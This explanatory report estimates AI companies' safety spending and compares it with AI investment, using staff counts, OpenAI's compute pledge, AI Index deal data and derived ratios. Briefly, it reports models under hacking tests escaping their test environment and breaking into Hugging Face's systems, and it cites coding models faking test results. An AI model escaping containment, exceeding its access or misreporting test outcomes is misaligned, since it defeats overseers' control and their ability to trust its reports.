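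Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way. They want a rule that still slows AI progress when companies adjust or reframe their projects to escape it, so they would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work pass as something else.

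Suppose a team trains a coding model to stop faking its test results. The project is safety research if judged by its aim, because a model that cheats on small tasks may deceive people about larger ones. But the model will also write better code, so the project counts as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's rule. If Anthropic sorted its work by aim to get its 6% figure, the figure would probably be lower under their rule.

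A company may count more of its projects as safety research if it wants to look responsible, or fewer if it is selling shares and wants to look thrifty. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing downplays how much the company would be willing to pay for safety, though there is no sign that Anthropic skewed the 6% in either direction. But if two companies reported 6% and 10%, the difference could come entirely from how they label their projects.

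Audits could help, though perhaps less than one would hope. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company logs every job that runs on its chips, along with its owner, code and data. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs using AI and human reviewers. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly sampled projects classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor checks the result. Dean and Larsen want companies to report these figures first in the safety framework that California law requires of large developers, and later in financial disclosures or some other channel with real liability for misreporting.

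They still consider this basic version too easy to game, but they think auditors could hold the error to about 6% with stronger checks. That would be tolerable for a capabilities share of 64%. If they mean six percentage points of compute, though, the error would be as large as the safety share Anthropic reported, so an audit accurate enough to enforce a slowdown could still be useless for measuring safety research.

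Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This makes sense when considering how to slow AI down, but not when estimating spending, because a company still has to pay fifty mathematicians with laptops even if they use almost no compute.

### Counting staff and papers

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated safety staffing at leading AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson concluded that investment in these roles looked like a rounding error compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

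Mentat, a website that summarises AI news, raises two fair objections. First, Olson's column did not explain the counting method or define "safety role", so the 373 could include alignment researchers, people who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff. Second, the average obscures large differences between companies. OpenAI had around 200 safety staff and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

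*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses a narrower count, which gives a very different result for OpenAI. It estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 15 full-time technical safety staff and Google DeepMind has 30, out of 604 across the field. Because the estimate covers only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, it misses people who do some safety work alongside other duties. It also relies partly on published research, so it could miss teams that publish little.

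OpenAI surely hired some safety staff between the two counts, but hardly enough to go from 15 to 200 within months, so most of the gap must come from different definitions of safety work. The lower count is probably more accurate for fundamental safety research, and the higher one for safety work of every kind. If spending is estimated by multiplying staff by salary, the higher count gives a figure about thirteen times larger at any given salary.

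Figures for the share of staff who work on safety also go out of date quickly. Three days after Olson's column, news broke that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If its safety teams stayed the same size, their share of the staff would fall by almost half.

Another way to estimate spending on safety research is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge, from titles alone, whether each of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind concerned safety. This is a reasonable way to track what companies choose to publish, but a poor guide to what they spend. If a company publishes its safety findings and keeps its best training methods secret, safety will look like a larger share of its research than it is. The method also counts a short blog post the same as a paper that took a year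 and thousands of chips.

### OpenAI's pledge and its monitoring bill

OpenAI has twice attached the figure 20% to safety, and neither time did it mean a fifth of its research spending.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The words "to date" matter because AI companies add compute so fast. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in mid-2023 and doubled it every year, it would have 1,600 units after four years, and the promised 20 units would be 1.25% of the total. If OpenAI meant to spread one year's use of those 20 units over the four years, the promise was smaller still, at 5 units a year.

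The wording set no yearly minimum either. Read literally, it allowed OpenAI to deliver nothing until 2027 and then everything at once.

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to do the work, but the team did not get the promised share. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI could argue that it pledged the compute to alignment work, which other groups at the company also do, and not to one team. But it hasn't been open about how much compute it has delivered, so outsiders can't check, and a yearly count should leave the pledge out.

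The second 20% figure dates from August 2026, when OpenAI announced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI will not charge customers for it. The company was responding partly to a July incident in which models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code.

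If the monitored work costs $100 million, monitoring it costs another $20 million. The percentage would be much lower across the whole company. For example, if the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add 2% to the total computing bill.

This money pays for safety but not for research. Running a monitor daily is an operating cost, like paying guards at a laboratory, and the OECD's rule on routine tests would exclude it. Adding the whole 20% to a research total would be a serious mistake, because OpenAI's monitoring bill will grow with its business even if it does no new research.

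OpenAI also bore a cost that no safety budget would include. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its own research systems and tested them with attacks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Such a delay can cost a company more than its safety team does. It can also distort compute shares. With less training under way, safety's share of OpenAI's research compute probably rose in those two weeks, even if the safety researchers used no more chips than before.

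### A worked estimate for Anthropic

A rough estimate is possible only for Anthropic. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to a chart from the trade publication R&D World, linked from Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). That is more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent on their ongoing research in the same period. If 6% of Anthropic's spending went to safety, it spent about $0.58 billion on safety in those six months.

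The sum mixes two kinds of share, because the 6% describes compute and the expense also includes salaries. A more careful version separates them:

safety spending = R × (c × s + (1 − c) × p)

Here R is the research and development expense, c is the fraction of it that pays for compute, s is safety's share of the research compute, and p is safety's share of the rest of the expense, which is mostly staff pay. The simple calculation assumes that s and p are both 6%. The table below shows the results under other assumptions.

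| Case | Compute as a share of expense (c) | Safety's share of compute (s) | Safety's share of other costs (p) | Safety spending, first half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple sum | Any | 6% | 6% | $0.58bn |
| Few safety staff | 80% | 6% | 3.4% | $0.53bn |
| Many safety staff | 80% | 6% | 15% | $0.76bn |
| Untypical week or generous labels | 80% | 3% | 3.4% | $0.30bn |
| The opposite error, with many staff | 80% | 12% | 15% | $1.23bn |

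Only the expense figure, the 6% and the 3.4% from Olson's count have a source. The other numbers are guesses, used to test how much the estimate changes.

If compute dominates the expense, the estimate depends much less on salaries than on safety's share of compute. Compute may well dominate. Buntz reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, has said compute for his own team costs far more than its employees. The figure for safety's share comes from a single week and relies on Anthropic's own classification. That week also falls outside the relevant period, the first half of the year, which had ended two weeks earlier.

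Research expense also differs from cash spending because US accounting rules require companies to include the value of the shares they give to staff. At a company valued at nearly a trillion dollars, this can raise the expense well above what the company pays in wages.

The staff count does not fit easily with this result. Even if all of the roughly 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked at Anthropic and each cost $1 million a year, they would cost $85 million for the half-year, about 15% of the $0.58 billion. The other $500 million or so would have to be spending on compute, at nearly $3 million per person in six months. Either Anthropic's safety researchers use chips on a very large scale, or the 6% includes work by many people whom Olson did not count as safety staff, or both. If it does include their work, a good part of the money may go to testing and securing products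 rather than fundamental research.

The $0.58 billion estimate is therefore reliable only to an order of magnitude. Anthropic's safety work in those six months probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Doubling the estimate gives about $1.2 billion for the whole of 2026. That could be too low because, by Gan's reading of the filing, Anthropic's compute spending had been doubling about every six months. If safety spending grew at the same pace, the year's total would be closer to $1.8 billion.

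Even the $0.30 billion case would come to $0.6 billion over a year, slightly more than private funders gave to AI safety in 2025. The $32 million estimate for four companies in 2023 is a poor baseline for measuring growth because it barely covered compute, which accounts for most of the new figure.

### What the other companies disclose

Outsiders can estimate the total compute that an AI company uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes such estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), including chips that the companies rent from others. Gan estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to research. Multiplying figures like these by the share that goes to safety would give a rough estimate of safety compute, but only Anthropic seems to have published that share.

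| Company | Figures from the company | Figures from outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | About 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026 | Some of the roughly 170 safety staff it shares with Google DeepMind in Olson's count |
| OpenAI | A pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023; a 20% overhead on the work it monitors | 15 technical safety staff in 2025; about 200 safety staff in March 2026 |
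| Google DeepMind | None known | 30 technical safety staff in 2025; the rest of the 170 |
| xAI | None known | Two or three safety staff |
| Meta | None known | Total compute only |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | None known | None known |

Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba are listed companies, so they report their total research and development expense. These totals also cover things like driverless cars, headsets and shopping software, so applying Anthropic's 6% to them would give a large but almost meaningless estimate of safety spending.

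Applying the 6% to OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's research compute is less absurd, but it probably overstates their safety work. Anthropic has a reputation for putting more of its resources into safety than its rivals do. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* opens with a ranking common in its author's social circle: Anthropic first, then Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then Meta and xAI, and last the Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This ranking is hearsay, and people outside China may know less about what Chinese companies do.

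## Counting investment in AI startups

Investment in AI companies is easier to count than safety funding, because startups often announce their fundraising and data companies sell lists of the deals. Even so, totals for the same year can differ by a factor of almost three. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives $344.7 billion of private investment and $581.7 billion of corporate investment for 2025. The data company Crunchbase counted $211 billion. None of these totals includes the roughly $410 billion in capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that year.

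### How the AI Index finds companies and deals

Stanford HAI gets its investment data from Quid, a company that uses software to search large collections of text. Quid holds profiles of more than eight million companies and updates them weekly. It takes deal data from the commercial database Capital IQ by default and fills gaps with Crunchbase, which helps it include young startups.

Quid identifies AI companies by searching company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The published method sets no minimum for how much of a company's business must involve AI, so an accounting software company that adds "AI-powered" to its home page could be counted, along with all the money it raises. Some of the recent growth may come from companies changing how they describe themselves, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

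The total for AI startups covers many kinds of company. In 2025, $143.2 billion of private investment, or 42%, went to a category that covers AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Data management and processing received $31.6 billion, internet-connected devices $14.6 billion, medicine and healthcare $11.8 billion, and self-driving vehicles $7.9 billion. A comparison of safety research with the building of powerful general-purpose models should probably start from either the $143.2 billion or the $170.9 billion that went to generative AI companies, which make systems that produce text, images or code. These two categories overlap, so adding them would count some investment twice.

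Private investment figures cover companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Stanford HAI describes this threshold as applying to a company's funding, while Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) describes it as a minimum for the investment. The difference barely affects the total, since 1,000 missing companies with $1.5 million each would add $1.5 billion, less than half a percent of the 2025 figure. It affects the number of companies more, because most startups are small.

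### Private and corporate investment

Private investment in the AI Index may include debt as well as shares. Stanford HAI defines the type of deal it counts, a private placement, as a company's sale of newly issued "securities (equity or debt)" to selected investors. A startup that borrows $1 billion from a group of lenders to buy chips may therefore count the same as one that sells $1 billion of shares. Lenders expect repayment with interest whether or not the company becomes hugely profitable, so the two deals don't represent equal bets on AI.

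Corporate investment includes private investment and three other kinds of deal. A buyer takes more than half of a company's existing ownership in a merger or acquisition, and less than half in a minority deal. In a public offering, a company sells shares or other securities to the public. Private investment made up 59% of the 2025 total, and mergers and acquisitions made up 37%, or $214.4 billion. The remaining $22.6 billion came from minority deals and public offerings.

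Much of the wider total never reaches an AI company. When OpenAI acquired io, a hardware startup founded by the designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion in 2025, the payment went to io's owners, but the deal still counts as corporate investment. If OpenAI had paid with money it raised from investors earlier that year, the total would include the same dollars twice, first as private investment and then as an acquisition. Corporate investment is a fair measure of business interest in AI, but a funding ratio should use private investment, which better measures new money for AI work.

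In 2020, private investment rose by 27%, from $58.2 billion to $73.8 billion, while corporate investment more than doubled. Most of the increase in corporate investment came from minority stakes and public offerings, which grew from about $9 billion to $108 billion. If safety funding had stayed the same that year, the ratio of corporate investment to safety funding would have roughly doubled, even though startups' private fundraising grew fairly slowly.

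### What the totals leave out

Neither total covers what companies spend on their own research, buildings or chips. Our World in Data, which republishes the figures, says they also exclude listed companies such as the big technology firms. This seems to conflict with Stanford HAI's appendix, which describes Quid's database as covering both public and private companies. Most likely, the figures can include deals involving listed companies but not those companies' internal spending. Either way, they omit Google's spending on its own models, so the AI Index leaves out one of the largest AI developers almost entirely.

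Some deals don't fit the categories. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from the coding startup Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. The deal resembled an acquisition in its effects, but Google bought a licence rather than a stake, so under the published definitions it shouldn't count as investment.

The amount is unknown for 324 of the 5,505 private deals recorded for 2025. Stanford HAI's average of $66.5 million per deal is correct only if the total is divided by the other 5,181 deals, so the total apparently includes nothing for those 324.

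Government money is also missing, which matters most for China. Chinese "guidance funds", which invest state money for both profit and policy goals, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $7.7 billion a year, which is large compared with the $12.4 billion of Chinese private investment in 2025 but only about 2% of the world total.

The US federal government put about $20.4 billion into AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Stanford HAI calls this modest beside the $285.9 billion of US private investment in AI in 2025 alone. Public spending averaged $1.7 billion a year over those twelve years, so the annual gap is far wider than the two totals suggest. Nearly all of this public money is for AI in general, so it shouldn't be counted as safety funding.

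### The series from 2017 to 2025

Each edition of the AI Index revises its figures for earlier years, so the safest way to follow a trend is to take the whole series from the latest edition. The totals below for private and corporate investment, and all figures for 2025, come from the 2026 edition. The generative AI figures for earlier years come from the 2025 edition or are calculated from its growth rates. The company counts up to 2024 also come from the 2025 edition, as reprinted in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. Amounts are in billions of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

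| Year | Private investment | Corporate investment | Private investment in generative AI | Newly funded AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 25.7 | 53.7 | | 983 |
| 2018 | 43.1 | 79.6 | | 1,234 |
| 2019 | 58.2 | 103.3 | | 1,198 |
| 2020 | 73.8 | 221.9 | | 1,406 |
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 | | 1,876 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 | About 4 | 1,601 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 | 28.6 | 1,891 |
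| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 | 33.9, probably revised upwards since | 2,049 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 | 170.9 | 3,499 |

Private AI investment fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, and corporate AI investment fell by 44%. AI investment as a whole was weak in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out, although funding for generative AI rose about sevenfold. Growth therefore looks much faster when measured from 2023 than from 2021, since private investment in 2025 was 3.3 times the 2023 figure but only 2.4 times the 2021 figure.

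The main series changed little between the last two editions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put private investment in 2024 at $150.8 billion, and the 2026 edition raised this by $0.7 billion after Quid found a dozen more deals. But according to the 2025 edition, Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which can raise the reported totals for particular years. A series built from each year's first published figure would therefore mix growth in investment with growth in the database.

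The generative AI series seems to have a break between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition put investment for 2024 at $33.9 billion. Growth from there to the $170.9 billion reported for 2025 would be an increase of about 400%, but the 2026 edition gives the increase as "over 200%". If that means between 200% and 300%, the revised figure for 2024 is between $43 billion and $57 billion, and investment probably grew threefold to fourfold in a year rather than the fivefold implied by the two published figures. Quid finds these companies by searching for phrases such as "generative AI" and "gen AI", so one plausible cause of the revision is that older companies have since added those phrases to their websites.

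The focus areas aren't comparable across editions either. The 2026 edition added "models" to the name of the largest category, introduced categories such as AI agents and cloud computing, and dropped others such as customer support.

Counts of companies are less stable than totals of money invested. The 2025 edition gives two figures for newly funded US companies in 2024, 1,073 in one chart and 1,143 in another, and the growth rate in the 2026 edition implies about 1,098. These small differences are a reason not to read much into a change of a few percent. Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025) notes that the $1.5 million threshold isn't adjusted for inflation, so it gets slightly easier to pass each year. This effect is too small to explain the 71% jump in 2025.

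Our World in Data also converts the investment totals into 2021 dollars, using US consumer prices. This makes its totals for later years lower than the AI Index's, although both use the same deals. The adjustment makes sense for comparing years, but a ratio of investment to safety grants should adjust both or neither. Adjusting only investment would make the 2025 gap look smaller than it was.

### Why Crunchbase's total is lower

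Crunchbase's own count for 2025, published with the events company HumanX, came to $211 billion, up 85% from $114 billion in 2024, as Çelebi (2026), in *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025*, reported. That was half of all venture capital in the world. The AI Index total is 63% higher, which may seem odd given that Quid uses Crunchbase's data. The gap isn't constant either:

| Year | AI Index, private investment | Crunchbase | AI Index total as a multiple |
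| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $104.3bn | $65bn | 1.6 |
| 2024 | $151.5bn | $114bn | 1.3 |
| 2025 | $344.7bn | $211bn | 1.6 |

Differences in scope probably explain most of the gap between the Crunchbase and AI Index figures. Crunchbase's figure is presented as a count of venture capital, while the AI Index, which draws mainly on Capital IQ, also includes private equity and can include debt. Quid's keyword search may also include companies that Crunchbase wouldn't label as AI.

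Crunchbase attributed $166 billion to US companies, according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026), against $285.9 billion in the AI Index. So about 90% of the difference between the two world totals comes from the United States. The main cause may be a limited number of very large US financings that the AI Index includes and Crunchbase doesn't, such as private equity or debt deals for companies that build data centres. Loose keyword matching is a less likely main cause, because startups everywhere like to mention AI, so it should spread the extra money more widely. Confirming this would take a deal-by-deal comparison of the two lists.

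Both totals are correct, but $211 billion is the better figure for comparing safety grants with venture capital investment in AI startups, while $344.7 billion is better if the comparison also includes other private financing. The choice changes the ratio by more than half, so anyone who publishes a ratio should name the dataset.

### A few very large rounds

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. The round equals 19% of all private AI investment recorded worldwide in 2025. It is larger than the amount all AI companies outside the United States raised combined that year ($58.8 billion), and larger than the worldwide total for 2019. It is also about 980 times the size of the average deal in 2025 ($66.5 million).

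Only the $65 billion is investment. The $965 billion is what the whole company would be worth at the price the new investors paid for 6% or 7% of it. News reports tend to lead with the valuation because it's bigger. Stanford HAI's timeline of 2025 does too, with "$183B" as the headline figure for a round in which Anthropic raised $13 billion, and "$23B" for the stock market listing of the data centre company CoreWeave, which raised $1.5 billion. Adding up the headline figures would overstate investment many times over.

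Large rounds already made up a substantial share of private investment in 2025. OpenAI's $40 billion round was 12% of that year's total and accounted for roughly a fifth of the growth. Without it, private investment would have grown by about 101% instead of 127.5%. OpenAI's round and Anthropic's $13 billion together made up 15% of the total.

| Size of deal | Deals in 2024 | Deals in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
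| Over $1 billion | 15 | 28 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 20 | 30 |
| $100 million to $500 million | 146 | 286 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 197 | 373 |
| Under $50 million | 2,951 | 4,464 |
| Undisclosed | 209 | 324 |

The AI Index recorded 344 deals of $100 million or more in 2025, about 7% of those with a known size. Stanford HAI doesn't give the amount invested in each size band, but TechBriefly reports that rounds of $100 million or more accounted for about $163 billion, or 77%, of Crunchbase's total.

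The average deal size of $66.5 million isn't typical, since 86% of the deals with a known size were under $50 million. The number of small deals also grew, from 2,951 to 4,464, so the boom isn't confined to a few famous companies. But a typical AI startup is much closer in size to a large safety nonprofit than the world total suggests. For example, Redwood Research's $36 million grant in November 2025 would have counted as a small deal in Quid's data.

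Some funding rounds are so large that the date one closes can change a year's ratio of AI investment to safety funding. If Anthropic had closed its $65 billion round in December 2025, private investment for that year would have been 19% higher, with no change in what companies were building. The timing of Coefficient Giving's biggest grants has a similar effect on safety funding totals. Averaging over two or three years would smooth out both effects, but it would also hide how fast the money is growing.

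The $65 billion is also a 2026 figure, so comparing it with 2025 safety grants would mix years. Our World in Data expects its next update from the AI Index in April 2027, so until then any total for 2026 must come from another source or cover only part of the year.

### Capital expenditure

Startups rely on investors' money, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fund their capital expenditure mostly from their own income and some borrowing. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the four companies' combined capital expenditure at about $410 billion in 2025, 19% more than all the private investment counted in the AI Index. In October 2026, Fortune reported spending plans for the year that add up to about $740 billion.

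Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon's capital expenditure also pays for warehouses and delivery equipment, and all four companies run ordinary cloud services, such as storage for business records. The companies don't separate AI from the rest in a consistent way, so $410 billion is an upper limit on what these four spent on AI assets. Other companies also build data centres, so worldwide spending on AI assets could be higher.

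The AI Index covers capital expenditure briefly and separately from its investment totals. It puts Google's capital expenditure in 2025 at more than $150 billion. That figure should be treated with caution because the chart beside it, based on research by the bank Citi, runs to 2026 and may include forecasts or annual rates calculated from a few months. Alphabet's annual accounts would be a better source.

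Adding the $344.7 billion of private investment to the $410 billion would count some money twice, because startups pay part of what they raise to cloud companies. The AI Index, using data from Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's spending on compute at $16.3 billion in 2025, most of it for rented cloud capacity. Nobody has published an estimate of the overlap, so it's better to show the two figures side by side.

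Capital expenditure also buys assets that last for years. If the assets bought with the $410 billion lasted six years on average, the cost of one year's use would be about $68 billion, plus a share of the cost of assets the companies bought in earlier years. A safety grant that pays a year's salaries is used up within that year. Dividing the full $410 billion by one year of safety grants is therefore a valid comparison of cash spent, but not of the resources in use that year.

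The Stargate venture, led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in US data centres by 2029. OpenAI has also signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for cloud computing from Oracle. It starts in 2027 and works out at $60 billion a year if OpenAI pays evenly. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 lists both commitments alongside completed deals, but little or none of the money belongs in a figure for 2025.

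### What the AI Index measures about safety

The AI Index covers safety as part of responsible AI, a broader category that also includes topics such as bias and privacy. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a companion project that ranks countries, measures responsible AI by counting papers submitted to six academic conferences. This count shows how many researchers work on these topics, but it is a poor measure of spending because a paper can cost a few thousand dollars or several million. The ranking has no indicator for money spent on safety research.

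The 2026 edition also cites tests of model safety such as HarmBench, which uses automated attacks to check whether a model will refuse harmful requests. According to the technology vendor Digital Applied (2026), the edition counts 362 AI incidents. Test scores and incident counts are some evidence of how safe AI systems are, but they don't measure spending on safety. That spending could easily rise as safety gets worse, since more incidents might lead companies to spend more.

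Job advertisements come a little closer to measuring effort. Lightcast, a company that analyses job postings, gives the AI Index data on the skills employers ask for. Its list for the 2025 edition had a group for ethics, governance and regulation, with skills such as "AI security" and "artificial intelligence risk". The 2026 edition adds "AI safety" and "AI alignment". Counting such postings could become a useful way to track demand for safety staff, but some may mention AI safety only in passing, and they don't show the cost of compute.

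The AI Index also draws on a yearly survey of companies by the consulting firm McKinsey. The 2025 survey had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, and the economy chapter uses their answers to show how companies use AI and whether it cuts costs or raises revenue. A question about spending on responsible AI would not measure spending on safety research, because most companies buy AI systems instead of developing them, and their responsible AI spending would go largely to legal compliance, staff training and checks on particular products.

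The $143.2 billion investment category has "research" and "governance" in its name, but it isn't money for governing AI. The 2025 edition attributes the category's size to large investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Stanford HAI advises against treating the total as a precise measure of any one of the areas it combines.

No edition of the AI Index appears to report a yearly safety research budget for companies, foundations or governments, so the Index can supply only the investment side of the comparison. A claim such as "Stanford data show that AI gets hundreds of times more money than safety" must take its safety figure from another source, usually a list of grants, which deserves at least as much scrutiny. The investment total can also include some safety money, such as funds raised by a for-profit safety startup whose website mentions AI.

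## Working out the ratio of safety funding to AI investment

In 2025, AI investment was about 220 to 5,800 times as large as safety funding, depending on what counts as investment and what counts as safety funding. Most of that range comes from the safety funding totals, the broadest of which is 16 times the narrowest. The ratios people quote in speeches and reports are harder to judge because they rarely come with both totals.

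### Nine ratios for 2025

Three totals can represent AI investment: $344.7 billion of private investment, $581.7 billion of corporate investment, and about $410 billion of capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

Estimating safety funding takes more guesswork. Donors gave roughly $100 million to fundamental technical research, the middle of a range from $55 million to $140 million. They gave about $566 million to all kinds of AI safety work. The broadest total adds government programmes, which spend up to $147 million a year, and the AI companies' own safety work.

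Nobody has published an estimate of company safety spending for 2025, so this one works backwards from the roughly $0.58 billion that Anthropic spent on safety in the first half of 2026. If that spending had been doubling every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending roughly did, it was $0.15 billion in the first half of 2025 and $0.29 billion in the second, or about $0.44 billion for the year. The estimate assumes that all other AI companies together spent the same amount. This is a guess, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind are large but seem to put a smaller share of their resources into safety. The broadest total is then about $1.6 billion, more than half of it from companies.

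| AI total | Safety total | Ratio, to one | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private investment, $344.7bn | Fundamental research, $100m | 3,400 | How much do investors put into AI companies for each dollar donors put into general safety research? |
| Private investment | All grants, $566m | 610 | How much do investors put into AI companies for each dollar donors give to AI safety in any form? |
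| Private investment | Grants, government and companies, $1.6bn | 220 | How does new money for AI companies compare with everything spent on safety? |
| Corporate investment, $581.7bn | Fundamental research | 5,800 | How does the value of all AI deals, including takeovers, compare with donors' support for general safety research? |
| Corporate investment | All grants | 1,000 | How does the value of all AI deals compare with all safety giving? |
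| Corporate investment | Grants, government and companies | 360 | How does the value of all AI deals compare with everything spent on safety? |
| Capital expenditure, $410bn | Fundamental research | 4,100 | How much do four technology giants spend on lasting assets for each dollar donors put into general safety research? |
| Capital expenditure | All grants | 720 | How does the four companies' building boom compare with all safety giving? |
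| Capital expenditure | Grants, government and companies | 260 | How does the building boom compare with everything spent on safety? |

The ratio changes by a factor of 1.7 at most depending on which of the three AI totals is used, but by a factor of 16 depending on the safety total. So the safety total is the first thing to check when a quoted ratio is surprising.

Of the nine ratios, 610 to one is the easiest to defend. Both totals consist mostly of outside funding, cover 2025, and come from published lists. The ratio falls to about 370 if the AI total is Crunchbase's $211 billion, and to about 300 if it includes only the $170.9 billion that went to generative AI companies.

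The ratios for fundamental research are much less certain. Private investment is between 2,500 and 6,300 times the research funding, depending on where in the $55 million to $140 million range that funding falls. These ratios also leave out fundamental research inside companies, which could be substantial. If a quarter of company safety spending went to fundamental research, the total would be about $320 million and the ratio would drop from 3,400 to around 1,100.

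The broadest total depends heavily on a guess at how much companies spend on safety. Halving that guess raises the ratio for private investment to 300, and doubling it lowers the ratio to 140. Some money is also counted as both safety funding and AI investment, since investors' money pays for safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, but subtracting $0.9 billion from $344.7 billion barely changes the ratio.

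None of the nine ratios compares spending on safety research alone with spending on other AI research. Investors' money also pays for sales staff and the chips used to answer customers' questions, and safety grants also pay for courses and conferences. The closest to a like-for-like figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, or about 16 units of compute for other research to each unit for safety. This estimate and ratios in the thousands can both be true because they measure different things.

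### Whether the ratio is rising or falling

In 2023, private investment in AI was $104.3 billion and the three main safety funders gave about $80 million, a ratio of 1,300 to one. Part of the fall to 610 to one in 2025 comes from better counting, because the 2023 safety total covers fewer funders and uses narrower definitions.

Coefficient Giving's own figures, $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, avoid this problem. Private AI investment was about 900 times the 2024 figure and 980 times the 2025 figure, so it grew slightly faster than safety funding from the field's largest donor.

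The ratio may well fall in 2026. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the year's planned capital expenditure by four large US cloud companies at roughly $733 billion. Private safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion. Capital expenditure would then be about 400 times safety giving, down from 720 times in 2025. Without the OpenAI Foundation's uncertain $250 million, the ratio would be about 460. Both figures are still partly forecasts, and the safety figure includes several large grants that recipients will spend over two or three years.

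### The figure of 10,000 to one

People sometimes cite a ratio of 10,000 to one and attribute it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to keep AI under human control. Russell has repeatedly compared AI investment with public research budgets, but the comparisons that can be traced include no total for safety funding and no ratio close to 10,000 to one.

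At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Russell mentioned figures of roughly $10 billion a month going into startups that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. He called this about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and asked how to direct such resources toward safety, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. The ratio is right only if the NSF's budget is also counted by the month. The NSF also funds physics, chemistry and biology, so Russell was comparing AGI investment with funding for American science in general.

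*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, makes a similar comparison. Its investment figure comes from an April 2023 Financial Times article by Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the UK government's taskforce on advanced AI models. Hogarth wrote that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to develop AGI. Russell put this at approximately ten times the NSF's budget for the same period.

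The two statements don't quite agree, since $20 billion a quarter is less than $7 billion a month. The July figure looks too high as a rate for the whole year, because it would come to $120 billion, more than the AI Index recorded for private investment in all AI companies in 2023. Hogarth's quarter also seems to have been exceptional, because $20 billion is 70% of the Index's total for generative AI companies that year.

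Russell returned to the subject at a United Nations event in 2024. According to the summary in *AI Governance Day*, a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Russell called the resources of academia and government "a drop in the bucket" and said that the private sector needed to do more safety research. This remark describes a large imbalance but, again, doesn't give a ratio.

The claimed ratio of 10,000 to one doesn't fit the totals for safety grants. For it to hold in 2023, investment would have to be $800 billion, four times the AI Index's corporate total, or safety funding would have to be only about $10 million. For it to hold in 2025, investment would have to be $5.7 trillion.

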